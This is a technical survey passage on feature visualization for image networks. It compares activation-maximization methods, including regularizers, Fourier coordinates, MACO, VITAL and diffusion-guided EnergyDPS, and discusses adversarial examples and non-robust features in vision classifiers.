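Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs and predicts their class. The last row is a stricter test because the visible content works against the right answer. If every training picture of a dog is labeled "frog", a network that relies on visible content will call the dogs in the test set frogs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, reports that research groups initially skeptical of these results later replicated and extended them.

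Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that the constraints that make optimized images readable hide features that are predictive for the network, and that an explanation of a standard network therefore cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which used small changes to photographs, aimed at whole classes. They did not show that the noise in an image generated from scratch for a hidden unit consists of the same features, and they acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes.

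*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features in medical images and notes that they look like noise in isolation. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist small changes, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. If that is right, these features both help and hurt the classification of ordinary photographs, and an account of a unit that leaves them out is incomplete.

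### Adversarially trained networks

If networks use non-robust features because nothing in training discourages it, a different training procedure should change the optimized images. *Adversarial training* finds the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $L_\theta$ measures the network's error and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. At each training step, an attack alters the images to increase the error as much as it can, and the network learns from the altered images.

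Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks both in the standard way and adversarially for *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They then maximized single activations in the layer just before the class scores, starting from noise or a photograph and using no regularizer. In the standard network, this raised the activation, but the image often looked much like the starting point or contained patterns that were hard to make out. In the adversarially trained network, it produced recognizable features. Maximizing the same activation from different starting images produced the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

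*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reported a similar result with a version of the training that needs less computation. Training with single-step attacks was enough to make the optimized images readable, though they were slightly less complex than after training with seven-step attacks. In both papers, readability was judged by eye.

Engstrom and colleagues used the same architecture for the standard and adversarially trained networks, including the same strides and pooling. These layers alone therefore cannot produce unreadable noise. They may still contribute, since adversarial training could produce weights that balance the uneven overlap.

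Engstrom and colleagues present the readable images as free of outside influence, because no regularizer shaped them. This is true of the adversarially trained network, but people influenced the network itself by choosing which changes it should learn to ignore. The resulting network differs from a standard one such as InceptionV1, and is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, so its images do not show what a unit in the standard network responds to.

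### Faults of one network, or interference between features

Two recent papers question whether non-robust features account for all the noise. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial examples that use such features from *adversarial bugs*, which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. To distinguish the two, they trained four more networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. A predictive pattern in the data should affect all the networks, whereas a blind spot should affect only the one under attack.

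Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to the attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Of the examples designed not to affect other networks, only 4% kept their false label and 86% returned to the correct one. When attacks could make only very small changes, a sizable share of the successful ones were bugs. Stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features, which are predictive. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Gradient ascent from noise has no limit on the size of the change, which suggests that its patterns are also mostly non-robust features, although they did not test such images.

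In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The directions of these features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Few features are active on ordinary images, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target direction by 0.1, and the attack raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they raise it by 1.

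On this account, the pattern looks like noise because it mixes small amounts of many features that are related to the target only through their overlapping directions. An optimized image with such noise would accurately show what activates the unit, but would be weak evidence of what the unit represents.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They also used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and found that the average in the last stage rose from 126 on clean images to 351 on attacked ones. This fits the account, but they could not directly change the overlap in a real network, so they could not establish how much of the vulnerability it causes.

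The readable images from adversarially trained networks do not distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict them. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, protects against the bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe, and appears to reduce interference. The comparison across several networks is more informative. It would be easy to make for noise optimized for a class score, because networks with the same classes share outputs such as "bell pepper". It is harder for hidden units, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another.

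## Penalties, random transformations and Fourier coordinates

Researchers constrain the search to get readable images from a standard network without retraining it. They write most of these constraints by hand, based on a general idea of what photographs look like. Each of these constraints suppresses noise, but also real patterns with the same properties, including some that units respond to.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, gave such constraints a convenient form. Instead of subtracting a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation, they alternated each gradient step with an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

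$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

This form also allows operations that correspond to no penalty, such as setting every faint pixel to zero.

### Limits on pixel values

The *L2 penalty* is $R(x) = \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image by shrinking all pixel values by the same fraction at every step, which Yosinski and colleagues implemented as $r(x) = (1-\theta)\,x$. They measured pixel values relative to the average ImageNet image, so the shrinking pulls the image toward that average rather than toward black.

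If the gradient stays the same, the image stops growing once the shrinking cancels each new step. With $\theta = 0.0001$, it stops at about 10,000 steps' worth of change, and with $\theta = 0.3$, at 2.3 steps' worth. Yosinski and colleagues found that the optimization fails altogether if the shrinking is too strong.

The penalty does little to reduce noise, because it shrinks coarse and fine patterns in the same proportion. For a unit in the first layer, $w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ is largest at $w/(2\lambda)$, which is the same pattern that Erhan and colleagues' limit on magnitude gives. The penalty does reduce contrast, so a unit that responds to very strong colors may appear to respond most to duller ones.

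### Total variation and blur

*Total variation* adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. *SALVE* calculates it as

$$TV(x) = \sum_{p} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2},$$

where $h_p$ is the difference between pixel $p$ and its neighbor to the right, and $v_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the pixel below. The sum covers every pixel that has both neighbors, in each color channel. The penalty for a few simple patterns shows what it discourages. The values below are for one color channel of 224 by 224 pixels, with black at 0 and white at 1.

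| Pattern | Total variation |
|---|---|
| One sharp vertical edge from black to white | 223 |
| Gradual change from black to white across the full width | 223 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels that differ by 0.01 | 703 |
| Black and white vertical stripes, each 2 pixels wide | 24,753 |

The penalty for a checkerboard too faint for most people to notice is three times the penalty for the sharpest possible edge, so it works well against noise. But the penalty for the stripes, which anyone can see, is 111 times the penalty for the edge. A unit that detects fur, feathers or woven fabric responds to patterns like these, and a strong penalty would keep them out of its optimized image.

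A common variant squares the differences and leaves out the square root. The penalty for the sharp edge is then 223 times the penalty for the gradual change, so the optimization blurs edges. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a general drawback of methods that penalize high frequencies, because they discourage edges as well as noise.

Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. A *Gaussian blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If the image contains a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels, a blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the height of the wave by

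$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a single blur leaves 0.7% of a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, 73% of one that repeats every 8, and 98% of one that repeats every 32. Ten blurs leave 5% and 82% of the last two, not counting what the gradient steps add back between blurs. Blurring thus amounts to an L2 penalty that is stronger for finer patterns. *Feature Visualization* notes that a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging mainly pixels of similar value, is slightly better.

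The image still contains faint patterns everywhere after shrinking and blurring, because nearly every pixel has some effect on the activation. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also tried setting pixels to zero if they were faint or contributed little to the activation. This leaves only the main object, but it also removes many small but real contributions.

They tested 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. For the "gorilla" output, one combination showed mostly coarse shapes, another fine detail, and a third a sparse set of important regions. They advised looking at all four, which is sensible because no single picture is the unit's preferred image. Because they chose the settings for recognizable results, the pictures are weak evidence that the network represents gorillas as people do.

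### Random transformations

Another approach is to look for an image that activates the unit even after small random changes. The search then maximizes an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale. In practice, the procedure draws one new transformation at each step, and the backward pass carries the gradient back through it to the original image.

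Random shifts, known as *jitter*, counteract the grid that strides put into the gradient. In the earlier example of a filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2, neighboring pixels had gradients of 1, 2 or 4. If the image moves at random by zero or one pixel in each direction, each pixel spends about a quarter of the steps at each of the four kinds of position, and its average gradient is (1 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25. This average is the same for every pixel, so the grid of bright dots disappears.

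Jitter does not suppress a fine pattern that activates the unit equally well at every position. Rotation and rescaling can, partly because they require estimating values between the original pixels. Halfway between a black pixel and a white one, the estimate is gray, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel can vanish, while a broad curve hardly changes.

*Feature Visualization* found even small transformations very effective, especially when combined with a constraint on high frequencies. But the image has to activate the unit across a range of positions, sizes and angles, so it may misrepresent a unit that responds only to an exact alignment.

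Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured how much the transformations reduce activation. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to optimize images for the class scores of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The class score was 12.4 without transformations and 3.22 with them, so most of the score without transformations came from patterns that lose their effect when the image changes slightly. The images made with transformations were also closer to photographs on both measures used in the study.

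### Fourier coordinates

Blurring removes fine patterns after they have formed. Optimizing numbers other than pixel values can also slow their growth. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $f$ (the number of cycles across the image), a magnitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its crests). In photographs, the magnitude falls roughly as $1/f$. Yosinski and colleagues suspect that this is also part of why gradients favor fine patterns.

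*Feature Visualization* optimizes a number $z_f$ for each wave and scales it so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical photographs. With the $1/f$ rule, the wave's coefficient in the image is $c_f = z_f/f$. One step of plain gradient ascent on $z_f$ then gives

$$\Delta z_f = \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_f} = \frac{\eta}{f}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial c_f} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta c_f = \frac{\Delta z_f}{f} = \frac{\eta}{f^2}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial c_f}.$$

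The scale multiplies the update twice, once when the chain rule converts the gradient and again when the step in $z_f$ becomes a change in the image. So if the activation is equally sensitive to both waves, a component at frequency 64 changes only 1/4,096 as fast as one at frequency 1.

The optimizer changes this ratio. *Adam*, which *Feature Visualization* uses, divides the step for each number by a running estimate of the size of that number's recent gradients. A gradient that is 64 times smaller then produces a step of about the same size, which cancels one of the two factors and brings the ratio closer to 1/64. In 2,560 steps, the component at frequency 64 therefore changes about as much as the component at frequency 1 does in 40.

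Gradient ascent is usually easier in Fourier coordinates because the coefficients are uncorrelated. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but this correlation is about the same everywhere in the picture, so the Fourier transform removes it.

Color needs a separate step, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel are also correlated. *Feature Visualization* measures their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ on the training images and computes its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $L$ for which $LL^\top = \Sigma$. The search optimizes three uncorrelated numbers $u$ and calculates the colors as $Lu$. As with frequency, the matrix is applied twice, first as $L^\top$ to the color gradient $g$ and then as $L$ to the resulting step in $u$, so plain ascent moves the colors along $\Sigma g$ instead of $g$.

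If the three colors each have a variance of 1 and correlations of 0.9, a change in overall brightness grows 28 times as fast as a shift from red to green, given gradients of equal size. This difference in speed suppresses the rainbow speckle common in unconstrained images. It also delays strong colors in the image of a unit that responds to them.

### A constraint or a different route

In optimization theory, such a change of coordinates is called *preconditioning*. It is less clear that it belongs with the constraints, because in principle it changes only the path the search takes. Every image has its own set of values $z_f$, so the search can still reach all images, and the activation has its maxima at the same images as before.

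A simple case shows how much the route can matter. Take the first-layer unit with the L2 penalty, whose best image is $w/(2\lambda)$. If plain ascent in Fourier coordinates starts from zero, the fraction of the way that a component has covered after $t$ steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\eta\lambda}{f^2}\right)^t.$$

After 2,560 steps with $2\eta\lambda = 0.01$, the frequency-1 component has reached its value at the maximum, the frequency-8 component has moved 33% of the way, and the frequency-64 component has moved 0.6% of the way. The image is therefore a heavily blurred version of the maximum. The frequency-64 component would need about 1.9 million steps to move 99% of the way, and the blur would then be almost gone.

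Networks are more complicated because their activations have many local peaks, and different coordinates can lead the search to different ones. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also change which peak it reaches. The activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was just slow. But with all other constraints off, the new coordinates still appeared to reduce high-frequency patterns.

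In a run of fixed length, Fourier coordinates therefore act as a constraint whose strength depends on when the run stops. Their advantage over blurring is that a fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently points toward it. This may happen for a real edge but not for noise, particularly if random transformations keep changing which noise would raise the objective. This may be why *Feature Visualization* got its best images by combining Fourier coordinates with random transformations.

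### The recipe of 2017

The standard recipe from *Feature Visualization* uses Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colors and random transformations, with no separate penalty on the image. For one channel of InceptionV1, it works as follows:

1. Start from random values of $z_f$ for each of the three uncorrelated color channels.
2. Scale the values by frequency, apply the inverse Fourier transform and convert the result to red, green and blue.
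3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
4. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
5. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
7. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding.
8. Run the network on the result and calculate the channel's activation.
9. Carry the gradient back through all these operations to $z_f$, and update $z_f$ using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
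10. Repeat from step 2 with new random choices, for 2,560 steps in all.

There are 55 combinations of scale and rotation, so each one occurs about 47 times during a run. Therefore, no single alignment of the image with the network's grid can dominate the result. The transformations apply only during the search, and the final picture is the untransformed image from step 2.

The settings suit photographs and the networks of that period, and may not work as well for other images or networks. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, applied activation maximization to classifiers of medical images and concluded that the simple form of the method gives too little insight into them. The classifiers' accuracy could rise while their optimized images became harder to interpret. Constraints designed for everyday photographs do not capture the regularities specific to medical scans.

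### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues report that the recipe also fails on newer image networks. Deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations, and for recent convolutional networks and vision transformers no number of transformations was enough. To find out why, Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to make ten optimized images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

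They suspect that scaling by frequency no longer suppresses fine patterns in very deep networks. This is plausible because the scaling only slows the growth of these patterns, and a strong or consistent enough gradient can overcome it.

Their method, magnitude constrained optimization or *MACO*, sets the magnitudes in advance. It writes each Fourier coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ is the magnitude and $\varphi$ the phase. The magnitudes are averages over a set $D$ of photographs and never change. The search optimizes only the phases:

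$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ its inverse. The motivation comes from experiments on human vision, which suggest that people recognize objects mostly by phase. The phases decide where the crests of different waves line up, and an edge appears where many of them do.

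MACO needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps, a tenth of the number in the 2017 recipe. MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency, so every image it considers has the same sum of squared pixel values. Erhan and colleagues' original method fixed only that sum.

Fixing the magnitudes prevents high-frequency noise from building up, but it also limits what the image can show. The magnitudes are averaged over many photographs, and most individual photographs differ from that average. A woven basket has more fine detail, for example, and a clear sky has less. If a unit responds to fine weaving, its optimized image cannot contain more fine detail than the average allows. MACO also cannot reduce a wave to zero when the wave has no effect on the unit, so the image has to contain material that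 does not raise the activation. This weakens the argument that everything in an optimized image is a cause of the unit's response.

Fel and colleagues partly deal with irrelevant material by using a transparency mask. They average the gradients at each pixel over the whole run and fade out the regions where the average is small. They also concede that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal some of what a network has learned, including patterns it should not rely on.

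### How MACO compares

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method and with optimizing pixel values under the 2017 method's transformations. They made 500 images with each method, one per class, and measured their similarity to photographs in two ways. The first measure is an image's distance from photographs of its class in a network's intermediate layers. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of a whole set of images with those of photographs. On both measures, lower values mean greater similarity.

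| Network | Measure | MACO | 2017 method | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Distance | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| FlexiViT | FID | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| ViT | Distance | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| ViT | FID | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| ResNetV2 | Distance | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| ResNetV2 | FID | 313 | 318 | 346 |

MACO has the best value in every row, though its lead in FID is small for ResNetV2. Both measures are somewhat biased toward MACO, because they give better scores to images that resemble photographs and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs. On these networks, the 2017 method was only slightly better than optimizing pixel values, and on FlexiViT its FID was slightly worse.

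A more independent test is whether other networks recognize the images. Fel and colleagues tested them on six other classifiers, which assigned 48% to 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the images from the 2017 method. Patterns that exploit weaknesses specific to one network should mostly fail this test, so MACO images probably contain fewer of them than the 2017 images do.

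An experiment with 174 people also favored MACO. Participants saw optimized images for a class and two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would activate the class output more. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no optimized images, while the 2017 images made no significant difference. The transparency mask had no measurable benefit. All the units were class outputs such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so the result may not apply to hidden units whose meaning is unfamiliar. The experiment did not include natural exemplars.

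Even after MACO, *VITAL* (2025) describes current methods as often producing unrecognizable images with repeated patterns. Its own method aligns optimized images more closely with the statistics of real ones.

### Use on sparse autoencoder features

Optimized images are still less common than real examples for sparse autoencoder features. In a vision transformer, the image patch where a feature activates most strongly may not be what caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, therefore trace the activation back to the patches that caused it. In their example, a feature for roaring faces needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

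*SALVE* optimizes pixel values for such features with the L2 and total variation penalties, and at each step it pads, shifts, rescales, rotates and crops the image. For one feature of ResNet-18, the noise first developed into circular shapes and then into objects dimpled like golf balls. This was an easy case, because *SALVE* had fine-tuned the network on only ten classes and this was the dominant feature for the class "golf ball".

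Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tested MACO on such features more widely. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's prediction and used MACO to make an image that activates all six. For a vision transformer, the classifier gave this image the same label as the photograph in 11% of cases when the units were ordinary neurons and in 99% when they were sparse autoencoder features. For the convolutional ResNet-50, using autoencoder features instead of neurons lowered the rate from 92% to 83%.

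Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the way transformers spread information across neurons. If six neurons carry only a small part of the evidence for a class, the classifier would not give the right label even to a perfect optimized image for them. The 11% is therefore not clear evidence against MACO. When Fel and colleagues applied MACO to a transformer's class scores, other networks often recognized the resulting images. The 99% shows that the images contain what the classifier needs to assign its label, but a person may still be unable to tell from them what each feature represents.

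## Image priors learned from real data

The constraints described so far come mostly from general facts about photographs, and an image can satisfy them and still be unrecognizable. A learned prior takes more detailed constraints from real photographs, either through a second network trained to generate images or through the activations that real images produce in the network under study. This makes optimized images easier to recognize, but some of what they show may come from the photographs rather than from the unit.

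### Searching a generator's inputs

A *generator* is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *code*, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used one as a prior for activation maximization. Their search changes the code $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z)),$$

where $G$ is the generator and $G(z^*)$ is the optimized image. The backward pass runs from the unit to the pixels, as before, and then continues through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

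The generator first learns what photographs look like by reconstructing them from the activations they produce in the network under study, according to Vitalab's *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2018), a summary of the paper. Each reconstruction should match the original photograph pixel by pixel, produce activations similar to the photograph's in a fixed comparison network, and be classified as real by a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

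This prior is stricter than Fourier coordinates, which slow the growth of noise but can still produce any image. If the code has 4,096 numbers, for example, the generator's outputs cover at most a 4,096-dimensional surface in the 150,528-dimensional space of images. The search cannot produce a noise pattern outside this surface, however strongly the pattern would activate the unit.

But the generator may also be unable to draw one thing without another. Suppose that it is linear, $G(z) = Bz$, and that the codes of ordinary photographs have uncorrelated entries with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of the photographs is then $\Sigma = BB^\top$. For a unit with activation $w \cdot x$, one step of gradient ascent on the code changes the image by

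$$\Delta x = \eta\, BB^\top w = \eta\, \Sigma w.$$

Now suppose the image consists of two numbers, the strength of the eyes and the strength of the mouth, each with variance 1 and with correlation 0.95 between them. A unit that responds only to eyes has $w = (1, 0)$, so $\Sigma w = (1, 0.95)$. Each step adds almost as much mouth as eyes, although the mouth has no effect on the unit. Ascent on the pixels would add no mouth. Real generators are not linear, but they can have the same problem wherever a change to the code affects both features.

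The 2016 paper *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* has a section on whether its images reflect the neurons' preferences or the prior. Almost a decade later, *VITAL* still describes this uncertainty as a key drawback of generative priors.

### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* starts from a random image and changes the pixels until the distribution of activations in several layers of the network is about the same as for a set of real *reference images*. It does not use a generator or maximize the unit's activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The method therefore has to retrieve real images before it optimizes, and those images strongly influence what the optimized image can show.

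To compare the distributions, the method sorts each channel's activations and pairs them by rank with the average of the references' sorted activations. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 5, 0, 9 and 2 on the current image, and the references' sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 7. The highest activation, 9, gets the target 7, the next highest, 5, gets the target 1, and the other two get the target 0. The squared differences are 16, 0, 4 and 4, so the loss is their mean, 6. Gradient descent changes the pixels to reduce this loss.

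This discourages the repeated patterns common in optimized images. In the example, the references have one strong activation and the current image has two, so the loss pushes the weaker one down. However, the ranking ignores where in the image an activation occurs, so parts of an object can end up in the wrong place. *VITAL* reports trouble with complex scenes, such as ambulances, and with unrealistic structure in some animals.

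If most of a unit's exemplars show animals on grass, matching their activations would also add grass to the optimized image. For hidden units, the method therefore multiplies each activation by a *relevance score*, an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the unit's response. Background channels have low relevance, so they have little influence on the result.

The main results for class outputs do not use these scores. When *VITAL* added them for the mushroom class "agaric", the image focused on the cap and the color of the spore print. Without them, the image looked more like a complete mushroom, including the stem. If the scores are accurate, the more recognizable image includes parts that matter little to the classifier. The paper describes this as a trade-off between helping people understand an image and staying faithful to the network's reasoning.

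The following results are for ResNet-50 and images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP is a separate network that matches images to text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics.

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
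| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

CLIP recognizes *VITAL*'s images almost as often as photographs, so they probably don't depend on weaknesses specific to ResNet-50. The method also worked better than MACO on 90 hidden units. Its optimized images activated their units more strongly than a photograph from the unit's top 50 in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 26% for MACO.

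### *VITAL*'s user studies

The researchers behind *VITAL* also tested their images on 58 volunteers, who completed three tasks:

1. They saw the name of a class and rated how well each method's image matched it, from 1 to 5. There were ten classes.
2. They saw real images that strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well the optimized images matched them, again from 1 to 5. There were ten sets of images, and the comparison was with MACO only, because DeepInversion cannot produce images for hidden units.
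3. They saw nine optimized images for class outputs, without any hint, and described each in a word or short phrase. A language model measured how similar the description was to the name of the class.

*VITAL* did best on all three tasks. On the two rating tasks, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. On the description task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs.

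When participants rated class images, they knew the answer in advance. The comparison with real images favors *VITAL*, which optimizes its images to match the activations of such images. The description task is the most convincing because participants had to work out the content for themselves. However, it covered only class outputs, so nobody had to describe an unfamiliar hidden unit from its optimized images alone.

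A second study, with 42 people, used the task from the MACO experiment, in which participants predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95.2% of the time with *VITAL*'s images, 88.9% with MACO's and 87.3% with images from Fourier coordinates. For four class outputs, they were right 100% of the time with both *VITAL*'s and DeepInversion's images. These differences are much smaller than those in the ratings, and they come from only 13 units. The comparison did not include natural exemplars.

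### Retrieval and optimization as distributions

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a common account of retrieval and optimization. They treat an explanation of a unit as a probability distribution $q$ over images. These images should strongly activate the unit on average, and $q$ should otherwise stay as close as possible to the natural image distribution $p$.

Retrieval with a cutoff $m$ corresponds to the distribution

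$$q_{\text{cut}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(a > m)} \quad \text{if } a(x) > m, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $P(a > m)$ is the probability that a natural image activates the unit above the cutoff. Optimization with a penalty $R$ returns the single image at which $e^{a(x) - R(x)}$ is largest. In probability terms this is a *mode*, the highest point of a distribution, which can look very unlike a typical sample when images have many dimensions.

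Zhou and colleagues propose to sample instead from

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0$, this is the natural distribution. A larger $\beta$ makes strongly activating images more common, but no image becomes impossible just because its activation falls below a cutoff.

They measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

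$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average, over images drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each image's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

For a given average activation, $q_\beta$ has the smallest possible divergence from $p$. The reason is that its definition implies, for any other distribution $q$,

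$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[a(x)] - \log Z.$$

If every candidate $q$ has the same average activation, the last two terms are the same for all of them. Only $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q_\beta)$ can vary, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = q_\beta$. The distribution $q_\beta$ changes how common an image is only according to its activation, so two images that activate the unit equally keep the relative frequency they have in nature. Any other change would move the distribution away from $p$ without raising the average activation.

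To see how this differs from retrieval, suppose that a unit's activation on natural images follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the explanation should have an average activation of 2. Retrieval then needs a cutoff of about 1.57, and its KL divergence from $p$ is 2.85, compared with 2.00 for $q_\beta$. About two-thirds of the images above the cutoff lie within half a standard deviation of it. With $q_\beta$, activations are spread around 2, and a third of the images fall below 1.57 and would show what a weaker response looks like.

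Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy example where each "image" is a point in two dimensions. At each of three average activations, $q_\beta$ was closer to $p$ than the truncated distribution was, and it changed less when they raised the average slightly. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns closeness to natural images, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as helping people understand a unit.

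### Guided diffusion

For real images, nobody can write down $p$. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and use the unit's gradient to guide its sampling. The method, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Calculate the unit's activation on this prediction, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
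4. Take the diffusion model's usual step to remove some of the noise, then add a multiple of the gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

This requires no training for each new unit, but it only approximates $q_\beta$. Exact sampling would require knowing how the activation changes the distribution at every noise level, which generally can't be calculated. The implementation turns off the guidance when the activation exceeds a preset cap. To reduce repeated textures, it defines the activation of a whole grid as 30% of the maximum plus 70% of the mean of the positive part.

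Other methods guide a diffusion model through text. DiffExplainer optimizes an artificial prompt, made of learned vectors instead of words, until a text-to-image model produces images that activate the unit. This limits the search to images that some prompt can produce, which matters little for a class such as "peacock" but more for a hidden unit that responds to a texture with no common name. DEXTER searches for a prompt of actual words. In one example, a feature with wing-like images, its best activation was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

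On one high-end graphics processor, generating an image took 96 seconds with EnergyDPS, 48 with MACO and 217 with DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but one search covers every feature. Zhou and colleagues present the search time as a disadvantage of retrieval, yet generating four EnergyDPS images per feature takes longer than the search when there are more than 11 features.

### The test on 100 features

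Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features from a sparse autoencoder variant they had trained on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, with averages of 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS.

Four people and two AI models then saw sets of four images for each feature, with the method's name hidden. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) through 2 (a vague hint) and 3 (reasonably visible) to 4 (very clear).

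| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human scores of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. These match the averages for only the first three of the four people. Including the fourth changes the averages to 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer but barely changes EnergyDPS's lead.

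In a pilot study run by the developers of EnergyDPS, all four human raters preferred the method, but by very different margins. Its lead over MACO was 0.13 points for the first rater and 2.55 for the third, so the average advantage depends heavily on who did the rating.

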